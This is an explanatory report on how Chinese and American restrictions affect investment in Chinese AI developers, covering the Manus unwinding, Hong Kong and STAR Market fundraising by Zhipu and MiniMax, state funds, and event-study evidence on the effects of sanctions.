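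Tencent, the venture firm HongShan and another early backer, ZhenFund, bought Meta's shares in Manus for roughly what Meta had paid, according to a Nikkei report relayed by 凤凰网 in *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Chinese media that regulators had led the transfer. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and the same three shareholders, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026).

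Meta seems to have recovered its money but lost the gains from Manus's growth. Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by June, partly because Meta's advertising system had helped sell the product. If the $4 billion valuation includes the new money, the existing shares were worth about $3.5 billion in October, $1.5 billion more than the price reported in August. A buyer in an open auction would probably have had to pay more than the August price.

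Manus also differs from the company Meta bought. Benchmark, a shareholder before the sale, appears to have left, so Manus's owners are now more Chinese. The October funding announcement came from Beijing Butterfly Effect, which *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) calls the parent company. Morgan Lewis had written in May that Manus dissolved its original Chinese entity when it left China. Either the Beijing company survived the move or the founders have since made a Chinese company the parent again. The second explanation would fit a report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, a process it will not begin before 2027.

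### Looking through the foreign registration

The Measures apply to investment in China, but formally the deal was an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The NDRC gave no explanation, so lawyers have had to infer how it applied the Measures to the deal.

The Chambers analysis bases its argument on the wording of the law and of the NDRC's decision. The law covers indirect investment, so a purchase abroad can count if it gives the buyer control of something in China. The NDRC prohibited the acquisition of a "project" and did not mention shares in any particular company, which let officials treat the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous history of the same product and team. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, calls this principle substance over form and expects officials to ask where engineers developed the technology and where the key staff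 and data are.

It is unclear how far the principle extends. On a narrow reading, Manus still had ties to China when Meta bought it. Meta's promise to end Chinese ownership and operations implies that some remained, and the Beijing company may still have existed. Lawyers had long advised that an offshore takeover could need a review if the target had a Chinese subsidiary, as an earlier client note from O'Melveny explained. On this reading, the Manus order was bold but not very surprising, and a founder who cut every tie and waited a few years might be free to sell.

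On a wide reading, technology developed in China stays under Chinese jurisdiction permanently. Morgan Lewis comes close to this view, writing that regulators looked to the origin of the technology "regardless of the company's current domicile". The facts of the case establish only the narrow reading. A founder planning a sale should probably assume the wide one, because officials do not have to say which reading they are using and no court will require them to.

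Officials still need someone they can pressure to obey the order. Meta had reason to comply because it sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, and because two of the people it most needed to run Manus were reportedly in China and advised to stay there. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

The United States acted similarly when it looked past the Cayman Islands registration of ByteDance's parent company and forced a sale of TikTok's American business. But the American government published its reasons and defended them in the Supreme Court, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the new company. Meta had to give up everything and received no public explanation. According to the Chambers article, private negotiations probably came first, because the Measures allow parties to consult the office and offer conditions, but the published decision does not confirm this.

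Each government's claim also strengthens the other's. Morgan Lewis points out that if Beijing can still undo the sale of a company that has left China, the US Treasury has grounds to say that the company never really left. Both governments may then still consider a start-up Chinese after it moves to Singapore to satisfy American investors, leaving it no way to restructure that suits both.

### Reported instructions to refuse American money

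Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing planned to stop leading technology companies from accepting American capital without government approval. In the preceding weeks, the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies, including Moonshot AI, to reject "capital of US origin" in funding rounds unless they had explicit permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters, relaying the story, also named StepFun and said that ByteDance had been told not to allow sales of existing shares to American investors without clearance.

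All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Beijing has published no such rule. A company that received the instruction would therefore have no criteria to meet and no deadline for an official answer, whereas the 2021 Measures at least partly provide both.

The phrase "US origin" may be broader than it looks, because dollar funds with Chinese managers often invest money from American pension funds and universities. The reports do not make clear whether officials count that money as American. If they do, Moonshot might need permission to take another investment from a fund that already backs it.

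The ByteDance instruction suggests that Beijing wants to limit American ownership, since blocking sales of existing shares keeps Americans from owning more of the company without reducing its funding. For Moonshot and StepFun, the instruction also affects new investment. If the Treasury adopts its proposed flat ban, both governments will be blocking the same investments, each out of concern that the other country benefits from them.

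A second report came in July, when Reuters wrote that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) over the previous month to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models. A single unnamed person familiar with the talks said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who can fund domestic AI start-ups. The Straits Times carried the story as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). It was unclear whether any of the limits would come into force, and the ministry did not respond to Reuters.

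The two reports are consistent, since Chinese rules often begin as informal instructions to a few companies. But the April instructions concerned American capital, whereas a rule on "who can fund" start-ups could also cover Gulf, European or even Chinese funds.

### New rules on moving money and people abroad

The security review covers foreign investment in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since strengthened control over outbound investment with regulations that it announced on 1 June 2026 and that took effect on 1 July. CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) describes them as a sweeping legal framework for influencing flows of capital and personnel across the border. The Straits Times says they tighten control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data and national security.

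China already had rules on outbound investment, mainly from the NDRC and the commerce ministry. According to the Chambers analysis, these rules could have applied to Manus if the Beijing company had contributed money, shares, technology or patents to the Singapore one. The commerce ministry said it was checking this but has published no finding. Nobody publicly stopped Manus from leaving in 2025, and officials stepped in only after a famous American buyer appeared.

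The new regulations probably matter most while a company is moving abroad. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou founds a company, sets up a Cayman parent, transfers the Chinese company's shares and software to it, and sends 20 colleagues to Singapore. Two years later she sells the business to an American company. The 2021 Measures would apply if a foreign fund gained influence over the business, and again at the sale. The new regulations cover outgoing capital, technology and staff, so they give officials grounds to act during the move itself.

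A founder who sets up an empty Cayman company may have little trouble, since the company has received nothing from China. Officials are more likely to examine the next step, when the company takes over the Chinese business so that she can raise dollars. The difficulty of that step will depend on how the ministries apply the regulations. The securities regulator is also discouraging foreign parents, reportedly by telling newer companies that have them to move back to China before they list.

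The rules give legal backing to controls on staff that already existed in practice. The advice to the Manus executives did not require a published regulation, and The Straits Times has reported that China expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private companies. Reuters' sources said that officials had begun investigating whether other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export-control law. An engineer offered a job in Singapore now has to consider her employer's legal position as well as her own.

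### Companies kept and founders who may leave sooner

Beijing's gains from the Manus case are hard to measure. Chinese investors own most or all of Manus, a fast-growing company that Meta had bought, and Meta has lost the product. The case also serves as a warning to other American companies. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan and colleagues that the decision could deter similar purchases.

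China regained less from the Manus order than it might appear. In August Manus said that it stored its data in the United States and Singapore, and its newest product was for users overseas. Meta worked alongside the team for months before the order, which cannot undo what Meta's engineers learned. Manus also built its agent on other companies' models, so Beijing did not regain a frontier laboratory. The stronger argument for the order is its effect on companies like Moonshot and StepFun, which train their own models and might otherwise have considered a foreign buyer. The policy seems to be working on them, since both have been moving their legal homes back to China, though their wish to list in Hong Kong explains at least as much of that.

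Investors bear much of the cost of these controls. A venture fund earns its return when a company lists or is bought, and Beijing has made both less certain. Zhou advises investors that they can no longer assume a sale to a foreign technology company will be possible. Suppose a fund thinks a start-up has a one in ten chance of being sold, and that an American company would pay $2 billion and the best Chinese buyer $1.2 billion. Without the American buyer, the expected value of a sale falls from $200 million to $120 million, and the fund should offer the founders correspondingly less. Small shareholders are in the worst position because they have no say when a regulator acts, a point Morgan Lewis makes about minority investors in companies that have moved abroad.

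Manus's investors did well, but the case still illustrates the problem because an unknown start-up would not have the help they had. Some of them sold to Meta and then bought back a larger company at the old price. Regulators reportedly arranged that transfer, with Tencent's money available and the whole industry watching.

The controls may also push founders to leave earlier. If officials can claim any technology that began in China, an ambitious founder who wants American money has a reason to leave before developing any there. Zhou recommends that founders consider from the outset where research will take place, who will own the intellectual property and whether key staff will be able to move. Some who follow that advice will decide to start in Singapore or California. China would then lose the company's early years as well as its sale, and the NDRC would have nothing it could order returned.

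The argument that the Manus order pushes founders to leave China earlier has no data behind it yet, because nobody seems to have counted those who did. Founders also have good reasons to stay, including a large supply of engineers and domestic investors who are eager to buy AI shares. The travel curbs make early departure harder too, but mainly for people who are already well known. They don't cover young, unknown founders, who can leave most easily.

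## Where restricted companies raise money instead

By September 2026 Zhipu had completed or announced share and bond sales worth about $9.6 billion in Hong Kong, 20 months after the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Developers that lose American investors can also turn to Shanghai's stock exchange, Chinese state funds, large Chinese companies and investors from other countries. Most of these sources have money available, but their terms differ a lot.

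### Hong Kong's two January IPOs

Zhipu, a Beijing spin-off from Tsinghua University that also operates as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and became the first developer of large language models to go public anywhere. It sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.3 billion ($558 million). It listed under Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules, which lets specialist technology companies go public while still losing money.

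Eleven cornerstone investors took nearly 70 percent of the shares in Zhipu AI's Hong Kong IPO, according to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. They included the insurer Taikang Life, the fund manager GF and the Asian investment firm Hillhouse (Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also listed "Beijing's core state-owned capital" among them. Caixin Global (2026) reported that some institutions stayed away because they thought the price was too high. The shares rose 12.4 percent on the first day of trading.

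MiniMax followed on 9 January. It sold 29.2 million shares, almost 4 million more than planned, at HK$165 each, the top of its range. This raised HK$4.82 billion ($619 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. More than half came from fourteen cornerstone investors, including Alibaba, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, South Korea's Mirae and several Chinese fund managers. The shares closed 109 percent higher on the first day (Yu, in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*).

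Press reports named mostly Chinese, Gulf or other Asian institutions as cornerstone investors in the two IPOs, and it is unclear whether Americans bought smaller amounts. At least with Zhipu, American funds had a legal reason to wait until trading began. Because the company was on the Entity List, signing a cornerstone contract would have risked breaking the outbound investment rule, but buying the shares on the exchange was legal.

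Entity List companies that make hardware have also attracted investors. Biren, a Shanghai AI chip designer on the list since 2023, raised $717 million in Hong Kong a week before Zhipu, and its shares rose almost 76 percent on the first day of trading, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Selling more shares after the IPO

The IPOs raised only a small part of the money. In July 2026 Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion by selling 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each to at least six investors, according to 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). That was more than seven times what it raised in its January IPO, from about half as many shares. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale, calls it the first follow-on share sale in the world by a standalone developer of language models.

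MiniMax raised HK$16 billion ($2 billion) in the same month, HK$9.54 billion of it from shares and the rest from bonds that holders can convert into shares (Davis Polk, *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*). That was more than it had raised in seven private rounds over four years. The shares sold for about HK$268 each, 62 percent above the IPO price, although the stock was falling because early holders had just become free to sell (Hsiao 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*).

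The main advantage of being listed is that a company can raise more money quickly. On 13 September Zhipu announced another share sale, worth HK$15.7 billion, and expected to complete it three days later. The CSRC could not delay the sale because it only receives a filing afterwards. The slowdown in Hong Kong approvals that began that month therefore hurt companies still waiting to list, such as StepFun, far more than the two that had listed in January.

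The price has been much less dependable. Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June and had fallen 76 percent by 14 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026). In September the company had to issue more shares than in July to raise half as much. The fall was probably partly because so few shares could trade at first, which makes it easy for a price to rise too high and then drop sharply. Cornerstone investors had promised to hold their shares, and pre-IPO shareholders in a mainland-registered company must wait 12 months to sell, so less than 3 percent of Zhipu's shares can have been free to trade in the first weeks.

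Even after the fall, investors valued Zhipu at roughly 400 times its 2025 revenue. American buyers might have paid even more, but their absence has not obviously hurt a company that can sell shares at that price.

Zhipu's September plan also included 20.1 billion yuan ($3 billion) of convertible bonds that pay no interest and fall due in September 2027. Holders can swap them for shares at HK$892.50 each. If the share price stays below that, most will want their money back, and the full issue is about 28 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. The company had already spent all or nearly all of its IPO money and roughly a third or more of the July money, so it may well have to raise more from investors before the bonds fall due.

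### Shanghai's standard for companies without profits

The Shanghai Stock Exchange opened its STAR Market for technology companies in 2019. Most of its listing standards require profits or revenue. The fifth instead requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan ($591 million), a large potential market, any state approvals that the main product needs, and an interim result showing that the technology works. For a drug maker, that result is permission to start a phase II clinical trial. All 20 companies that had listed under the fifth standard by mid-2025 made new drugs, according to 智谱资讯's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026), a business newspaper's report reposted on an investor forum.

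On 17 June 2026 the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, extended the standard to developers of large AI models, and the exchange published guidelines the same day. For these developers, the interim result is at least one launched model product that customers use on a large scale (Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026)). A company can show this with its number of users, recent calls to its model, or downloads. It also has to report how its models ranked in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year. Shen (2026) notes in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* that applicants also need clear plans for making money.

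The full Chinese text from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) requires a company's core products to fall within the national science strategy and the industries that state policy encourages. Leading a national AI project counts in the company's favour. A developer with business abroad must comply with the rules on technology exports and cross-border data, and its bankers must check that it does. The CSRC and the exchange can therefore look into a transfer of engineers or software to Singapore while the company is seeking their permission to sell shares.

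Zhipu was the first large developer to move. On 1 June, two weeks before the extension, it announced that it wanted to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on the STAR Market, including 12 billion for its general-purpose models (财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026)). It had lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, so it could not have met a standard that required profits. In July it denied reports that it had withdrawn (可's *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (2026)) and said it had finished the tutoring in listed-company duties that Chinese applicants must complete. ModelBest, a Beijing company whose models run on phones and in cars, began its own tutoring in August with CITIC Securities as its sponsor (Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026)). Chinese newspapers reported in June that MiniMax was also planning a mainland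 listing.

None of the restricted companies seems to have completed a mainland listing yet. Zhipu was still planning its listing in mid-September, and the mainland exchanges accepted very few applications of any kind between July and early November. Raising money in Shanghai has so far been much slower than in Hong Kong, where Zhipu raised twice its planned sum in July.

A mainland listing would still be useful to Zhipu as insurance. The US Treasury could put the company on its list of military-industrial companies, as it did with SenseTime, and index funds around the world would then sell the Hong Kong shares. Most buyers on the STAR Market are Chinese and would not have to sell.

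### State funds and their terms

Government guidance funds invest public money alongside private investors in industries that officials want to promote. China had more than 2,000 of them by the end of 2023, most of them local. In January 2025 the central government added a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, most of it from the state's chip fund. That December it launched a national fund for start-ups with 100 billion yuan of central money, which officials hope to increase to about a trillion yuan with contributions from local governments and private investors.

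Government-affiliated investors took part in about 16 percent of Chinese start-up funding rounds in early 2025, up from less than 5 percent a decade earlier, according to PitchBook figures that KrASIA published. Cities have been the most visible state investors in model developers. Companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu in March 2025, and two Shanghai state companies added another 1 billion yuan in July.

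Cities that invest usually want local business activity in return. Guidance funds have often required the venture managers they back to invest one and a half to two times the city's contribution in local companies, so a manager who takes 100 million yuan from Chengdu would have to invest 150 to 200 million yuan there. When a city buys shares directly, it tends to expect a local subsidiary with staff and tax payments, so a developer with five cities as shareholders can end up with five offices it would not otherwise have opened. In January 2025, the State Council told local governments to lower or drop the reinvestment quotas.

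Buyback clauses can be more dangerous. Chinese venture contracts commonly oblige the company or its founder to buy the shares back with interest if the company has not listed by a certain date. Private funds use these clauses too, but state investors have more reason to enforce them because officials can get into trouble for losing public money. Suppose a state fund invests 500 million yuan and the contract requires a listing within five years or repayment at 8 percent simple interest. If the company misses the date, it owes 700 million yuan. The CSRC partly controls whether the company can list in time, so one part of the state can cause the company to default on a debt to another part.

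State investors can also ask for a say in how the company is run, even when they invest little. In 2021 a state-owned vehicle bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

Large Chinese companies are the main domestic alternative to state funds. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round, according to the newspaper report that 智谱资讯 reposted. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan, and the other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com and NetEase. They had to invest without voting rights, through a partnership that Liang manages. Few founders could get such terms, but DeepSeek could turn investors down because it had the best-known Chinese models and had run for years on Liang's money.

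### Money from the Gulf, Asia and Europe

Gulf investors were buying into Chinese model developers before Zhipu and MiniMax went public. Prosperity7, the Saudi venture fund that had to give up its stake in the chip start-up Rain AI, joined a round of about $400 million in Zhipu in 2024. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund was one of the main buyers in the MiniMax IPO, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). Eastspring, a Singapore-based fund manager owned by the British insurer Prudential, also bought shares (Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9*). Other European investors have been much less visible than Asian ones.

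American outbound rules do not bind these investors, but Washington can still influence them because Gulf states want American AI chips, and the licences depend partly on their ties to China. A fund linked to G42 had sold its Chinese holdings, including ByteDance shares, by early 2024, while G42 was trying to satisfy American officials. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority nevertheless bought a stake in MiniMax, perhaps because the stake was passive and MiniMax is on no American blacklist.

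American allies have mostly studied the problem. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed that controls on outbound investment could be important, and they have since gone their own ways:

- The European Commission recommended in January 2025 that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report by mid-2026. The recommendation does not bind them and bans nothing.
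- Britain can use its National Security and Investment Act against some outbound deals, for instance if a British company puts technology into a Chinese joint venture. A British fund that buys a small stake in a Chinese developer is normally outside the Act.
- Japan requires advance notice of outward investment in a few sectors such as weapons and fishing, and AI is not among them.

None of them has gone nearly as far as Washington, and even if they did, the Gulf and much of Asia would remain open.

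### How complete the substitutes are

| Source of money | Speed | Size | Price and conditions | Expertise and contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Days for a listed company, many months for a new one | Up to about $5 billion at a time | High valuations that can fall quickly | Little, since most buyers are passive |
| STAR Market | Slow so far | Zhipu wants $2.2 billion | Must fit state strategy and export rules | Little |
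| State funds | Can be quick when cities compete | Usually under $150 million per city | Local offices, buyback duties, sometimes a board seat | Public contracts and help with permits |
| Large Chinese companies | Depends on the deal | More than $4 billion in DeepSeek's case | Depends on the founder's bargaining power | Cloud computing, customers, engineers |
| Gulf and Asian funds | Quick in an IPO | Smaller stakes so far | Few visible conditions | Some help with foreign markets |

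Money is the easiest thing to replace for developers that are already well known. They would struggle to match the $65 billion that Anthropic reportedly raised in a single private round, but American venture firms were never likely to invest that much in a Chinese company. Some kinds of American expertise are harder to replace than others. Alibaba can give a start-up computing power and thousands of business customers, which are probably worth more to it than advice from a California venture capitalist. But none of the alternative investors fully replaces American help with sales and hiring in the United States.

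Older companies have more ways to raise money. Zhipu and MiniMax had models, users and several years of private funding when they listed. A start-up with eight engineers cannot sell shares in Hong Kong, does not meet the STAR standard, and is too small to interest a sovereign fund. It needs venture capital, and both the American and Chinese restrictions apply to that.

### Two governments pushing the same way

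If the Treasury has adopted its proposed flat ban by 2027, American venture firms will not be able to invest in an eight-person start-up in Beijing. Dollar funds from elsewhere will, but they usually want a Cayman parent, and the CSRC reportedly no longer clears new companies with that structure for listings abroad. That leaves mainly yuan funds, which get most of their money from government bodies and state-owned companies. If the start-up does well, the simplest place for it to go public is Shanghai, where it has to show that its work fits national strategy.

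Zhipu fits this pattern on the American side. The money from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu arrived within about two months of its addition to the Entity List. The listing may not have caused these investments, since Zhipu already had state shareholders and Chinese cities were trying to attract AI companies that spring after DeepSeek's success. But it did not make private foreign investors more willing to invest. On the Chinese side, StepFun raised part of its May round from the Hong Kong government's investment company, weeks after officials had reportedly told it not to accept American money without permission.

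Restricting access to capital markets puts less pressure on companies that can raise money elsewhere. MiniMax has backing from Abu Dhabi and Alibaba, and DeepSeek's investors have no voting rights. Manus's buyers were also private companies, although regulators reportedly led the transfer.

This result is awkward for the Treasury. American investors in a Chinese developer would at least have had reason to want it to sell abroad and keep some distance from the government. A city fund in Hangzhou has no such reason, and it does not file investment notices with the Treasury.

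## What the restrictions did to investment

American investors have almost disappeared from Chinese start-ups since 2018. Most left before the outbound investment rule took effect in January 2025, and they had many other reasons to leave. Researchers have isolated the effects of several American measures, but mostly on share prices or on industries other than AI.

### How much American money there was

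The usual baseline comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which used the commercial database Crunchbase to count investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17 percent. Those deals brought in $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised.

CSET's $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all funding, is the full size of every round with at least one American investor, including what everyone else contributed. If an American chip maker put $20 million into a $600 million round, the whole $600 million counts. The 37 percent is therefore not the American share of the money, though people often read it that way. CSET does not know how much Americans contributed. If they put up a quarter of the money in those rounds, they supplied only about 9 percent of all funding.

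The deals that included American investors averaged about $100 million, compared with $37 million for the rest. Yet 91 percent of the deals with American investors were at venture stages, such as angel and seed rounds, which are usually small. A few very large rounds therefore probably account for much of the $40.2 billion, and large rounds tend to have many investors.

The true figure could also be higher than 37 percent. Crunchbase normally names the fund that joined a round and not the institutions that invested in that fund, so a dollar fund run from Beijing with money from American universities would probably count as Chinese.

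The CSET figures are unusual in covering AI companies specifically. They fit the Treasury's argument about know-how better than the argument about money, since Americans mostly invested early, when a start-up needs advice most. But the figures stop in 2021, so they don't cover the effects of the later restrictions.

### The fall in foreign money

Shanghai DZH, a financial data provider, found that foreign investors supplied about half of Chinese start-up funding in 2018. In the first eight months of 2025 they supplied $6.6 billion, just over 10 percent, according to KrASIA. Dealroom, another data provider, estimates that American investors' share fell from over 20 percent in 2017 and 2018 to under 2 percent by early 2025, China Innovation Watch reported.

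The databases disagree widely about the total. DZH's figures imply that Chinese start-ups raised roughly $60 billion in those eight months of 2025, while Dealroom counted $6.9 billion in the first quarter. Crunchbase recorded $33 billion for all of 2024, down 32 percent from 2023, according to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*. Trends are therefore fairly trustworthy only within a single database.

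These figures cover start-ups of every kind, and AI developers have probably done better than most. DeepSeek's June 2026 round alone raised more than the foreign money DZH counted for eight months of 2025.

Foreign venture investment in China fell fastest before the American rule on outbound investment existed. Jiang and Chen, reporters at the South China Morning Post, put it at $3.7 billion in 2023, 60 percent less than in 2022 and about a tenth of the 2021 peak. President Biden did not sign the order behind the rule until August 2023.

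### What share prices show

Share prices react to news within hours, so researchers often use them to measure the effect of a single announcement. In an event study, they estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. Suppose the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as an index. If the index rises 1 percent on the day Washington announces a sanction, the shares should rise 1.2 percent. If they fall 5 percent instead, the "abnormal return" is −6.2 percent, and the researchers attribute it to the announcement. They often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked or investors were slow to react. The method assumes that nothing else important happened to the company on those days, and it measures what investors expected, which may turn out to be wrong.

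*Estimating the Boundaries of Economic Coercion in the US-China Relationship* (Kalyanpur, Newman and Zhang, 2021) studied the American orders of 6 August 2020 against TikTok and against WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Over five days, Tencent's shares did 12 percent worse than expected. The paper's headline loss of more than 20 percent for targeted companies is a thin basis for a general estimate because it averages only Tencent and Fastly, an American cloud company that got about 12 percent of its revenue from TikTok.

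The shares of 168 US-listed Chinese companies that Washington did not name did about 4 percent worse than expected over the same five days, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. More than 100 Chinese companies listed in the United States during Trump's first term, almost as many as during Obama's eight years in office. So naming one company did not seem to scare investors away from the others. However, the orders did not ban anyone from holding shares, and a court blocked the WeChat order before it took effect.

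The HFCAA's threat of delisting over audit inspections affected nearly every Chinese company listed in New York at once. *The Cost of Potential Delisting of U.S.-Listed Chinese Companies* (2024) compares more than 100 of them with the American market and with about 30 U.S.-listed companies from other Asian countries. The table gives the average difference in returns over the five days around each event.

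| Event | Against the American market | Against other Asian companies |
|---|---|---|
| Senators introduce the bill, 28 March 2019 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Senate passes it, 20 May 2020 | −5.8% | No clear change |
| House passes it, 2 December 2020 | −6.3% | −7.0% |
| President signs it, 18 December 2020 | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Audit agreement with China, 26 August 2022 | +3.0% | +2.2% |

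The rise when Trump signed the bill is odd. The paper attributes it to investors' hope that the law would push Beijing into a deal. That did happen, though 20 months later. Investors could also have been recovering from the shock of the House vote.

The paper's long-run figures are far larger. Between March 2019 and the end of 2022, the median Chinese company in the sample lost 76 percent of its value while the median company from elsewhere in Asia gained 11 percent, a gap of 87 percentage points. The paper links this gap to the delisting threat because shares in Shanghai kept pace with the other Asian companies. But Shanghai's index contains many banks and industrial companies, whereas many of the Chinese companies in New York ran internet platforms or tutoring businesses, which Beijing punished in 2021. By its own account, the paper leaves out political and macroeconomic factors. If the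 threat had caused most of the loss, its removal in August 2022 should have produced a much bigger recovery than 2 or 3 percent.

*From Wall Street to Hong Kong* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) better separates the effect of the threat from China's other troubles. It compares Chinese companies that traded only in the United States with those that also traded in Hong Kong, such as Alibaba and Baidu. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose New York-only shares gain 2 percent and dual-listed shares gain 3 percent before a new rule, then lose 20 percent and 7 percent after it. The gap between the groups has grown from 1 percentage point to 13, so the estimated benefit of the Hong Kong listing is 12 points. Bad news that hits both groups equally does not change the estimate. The estimate is right only if the gap would have stayed the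 same without the rule.

The SEC adopted its final HFCAA rule on 2 December 2021. Over the next three months, the dual-listed companies returned 8 to 15 percent more than the others. They also returned about 13 percent more than companies that qualified for a Hong Kong listing but did not have one, so size or quality probably does not explain the difference.

Companies like Alibaba still did 7 to 10 percent worse than similar companies listed only in Hong Kong, which is perhaps the best estimate of what the threat cost them. For a company worth $54 billion, the average in the study, that is a loss of roughly $4 billion to $5 billion. Even this estimate may be too high, because Didi announced its departure from New York in the same month and investors could have been reacting to Beijing as well as to the SEC.

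### The securities ban and its new buyers

The ban on buying shares in companies with alleged military ties has had less careful study. Most of the evidence is price movements with no comparison group. China Telecom's shares fell 10.4 percent after the November 2020 order, their biggest drop in 12 years, according to Fortune (2020). Caixin Global (2021) described sell-offs in Hong Kong as American holders hurried to sell their shares.

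Shares in the banned Chinese companies rebounded in January 2021 as other buyers stepped in, with the state oil company CNOOC up 16 percent and the chip maker SMIC up 10 percent, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Sanctions-hit Chinese firms surge as global buyers swoop in*. An essay published by T.wai, a research institute in Turin, argues that the ban, on balance, brought more mainland, Asian and European money into the banned shares. But Hong Kong shares were rising generally that month, so some of the rebound would probably have happened anyway.

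*De-Risking US Securities Investment in China* (Hanemann and Qi, 2024) found that American funds generally avoid blacklisted companies but struggle to avoid companies with indirect ties to them.

Forced selling does little direct harm to a company that isn't issuing shares, so it matters more whether banned companies could still raise money. CloudWalk, a Chinese face-recognition company, is the clearest AI case besides SenseTime. It raised 1.72 billion yuan ($258 million) from domestic investors on Shanghai's STAR Market in the days before the June 2022 deadline for Americans to sell, according to a report reposted by CCAS, an Indian think tank. Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of Chinese defence policy, nonetheless said in Free Malaysia Today's *China's US-sanctioned military companies tap new shareholders* (2022) that the sanctions had "a major impact" on firms that relied on American capital.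 He also thought they had led Beijing to support those firms much more, which may be why the impact is hard to see in their fundraising.

### When foreign investors have to leave

The strongest evidence on venture capital comes from the United States, where the 2018 law FIRRMA extended CFIUS reviews to minority stakes in start-ups. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, reviews the research. Paine's own work uses difference-in-differences to compare industries the law targeted with industries it did not.

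Chinese venture funds backed about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the targeted industries, relative to other industries. The total number of start-ups that received venture money in the targeted industries fell by 10 percent, which is surprisingly large because Chinese investors had joined only about a tenth of the rounds. Losing 39 percent of those rounds would directly affect only about 4 in every 100 rounds overall, so other investors must have pulled back too.

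American venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29 percent compared with their investment abroad. One reason is that Chinese funds had offered help that was hard to replace. American biotech start-ups with Chinese backers were 22 percent more likely to register drug trials in China. Start-ups that had taken Chinese money also found it harder to raise their next round, especially if their last one was long ago. New investors may have taken the loss of a backer as a bad sign. Earlier research cited in *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* suggests that domestic buyers do not replace foreign ones in takeovers.

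Some of the 39 percent may reflect timing. Chinese venture funding in US start-ups reached a record $3 billion in 2018 because investors rushed to close deals before Congress passed FIRRMA that August, according to The Star's *Chinese tech investors flee Silicon Valley as Trump tightens scrutiny* (2019). Any deal planned for 2019 that closed early raised the "before" figure and lowered the "after" one, making the law's effect look larger than it was.

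Paine and her co-authors also found evidence for the security concern behind FIRRMA. Between 1976 and 2015, after a foreign company invested in an American start-up, patenting in the same technology rose in the investor's home country. The rise was larger when that country lagged in the field, and Chinese companies' investments were associated with two to three times the average rise. After FIRRMA, Chinese biotech companies fell further behind American companies with the same Chinese investors.

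The chapter's example of the dilemma is Kateeva, a company that MIT-trained scientists founded in 2008 to make printers for display screens. American venture firms lost interest in such expensive hardware, and in 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display makers. Its technology and manufacturing then seem to have gradually moved to China. Without the Chinese money, Kateeva might have failed sooner.

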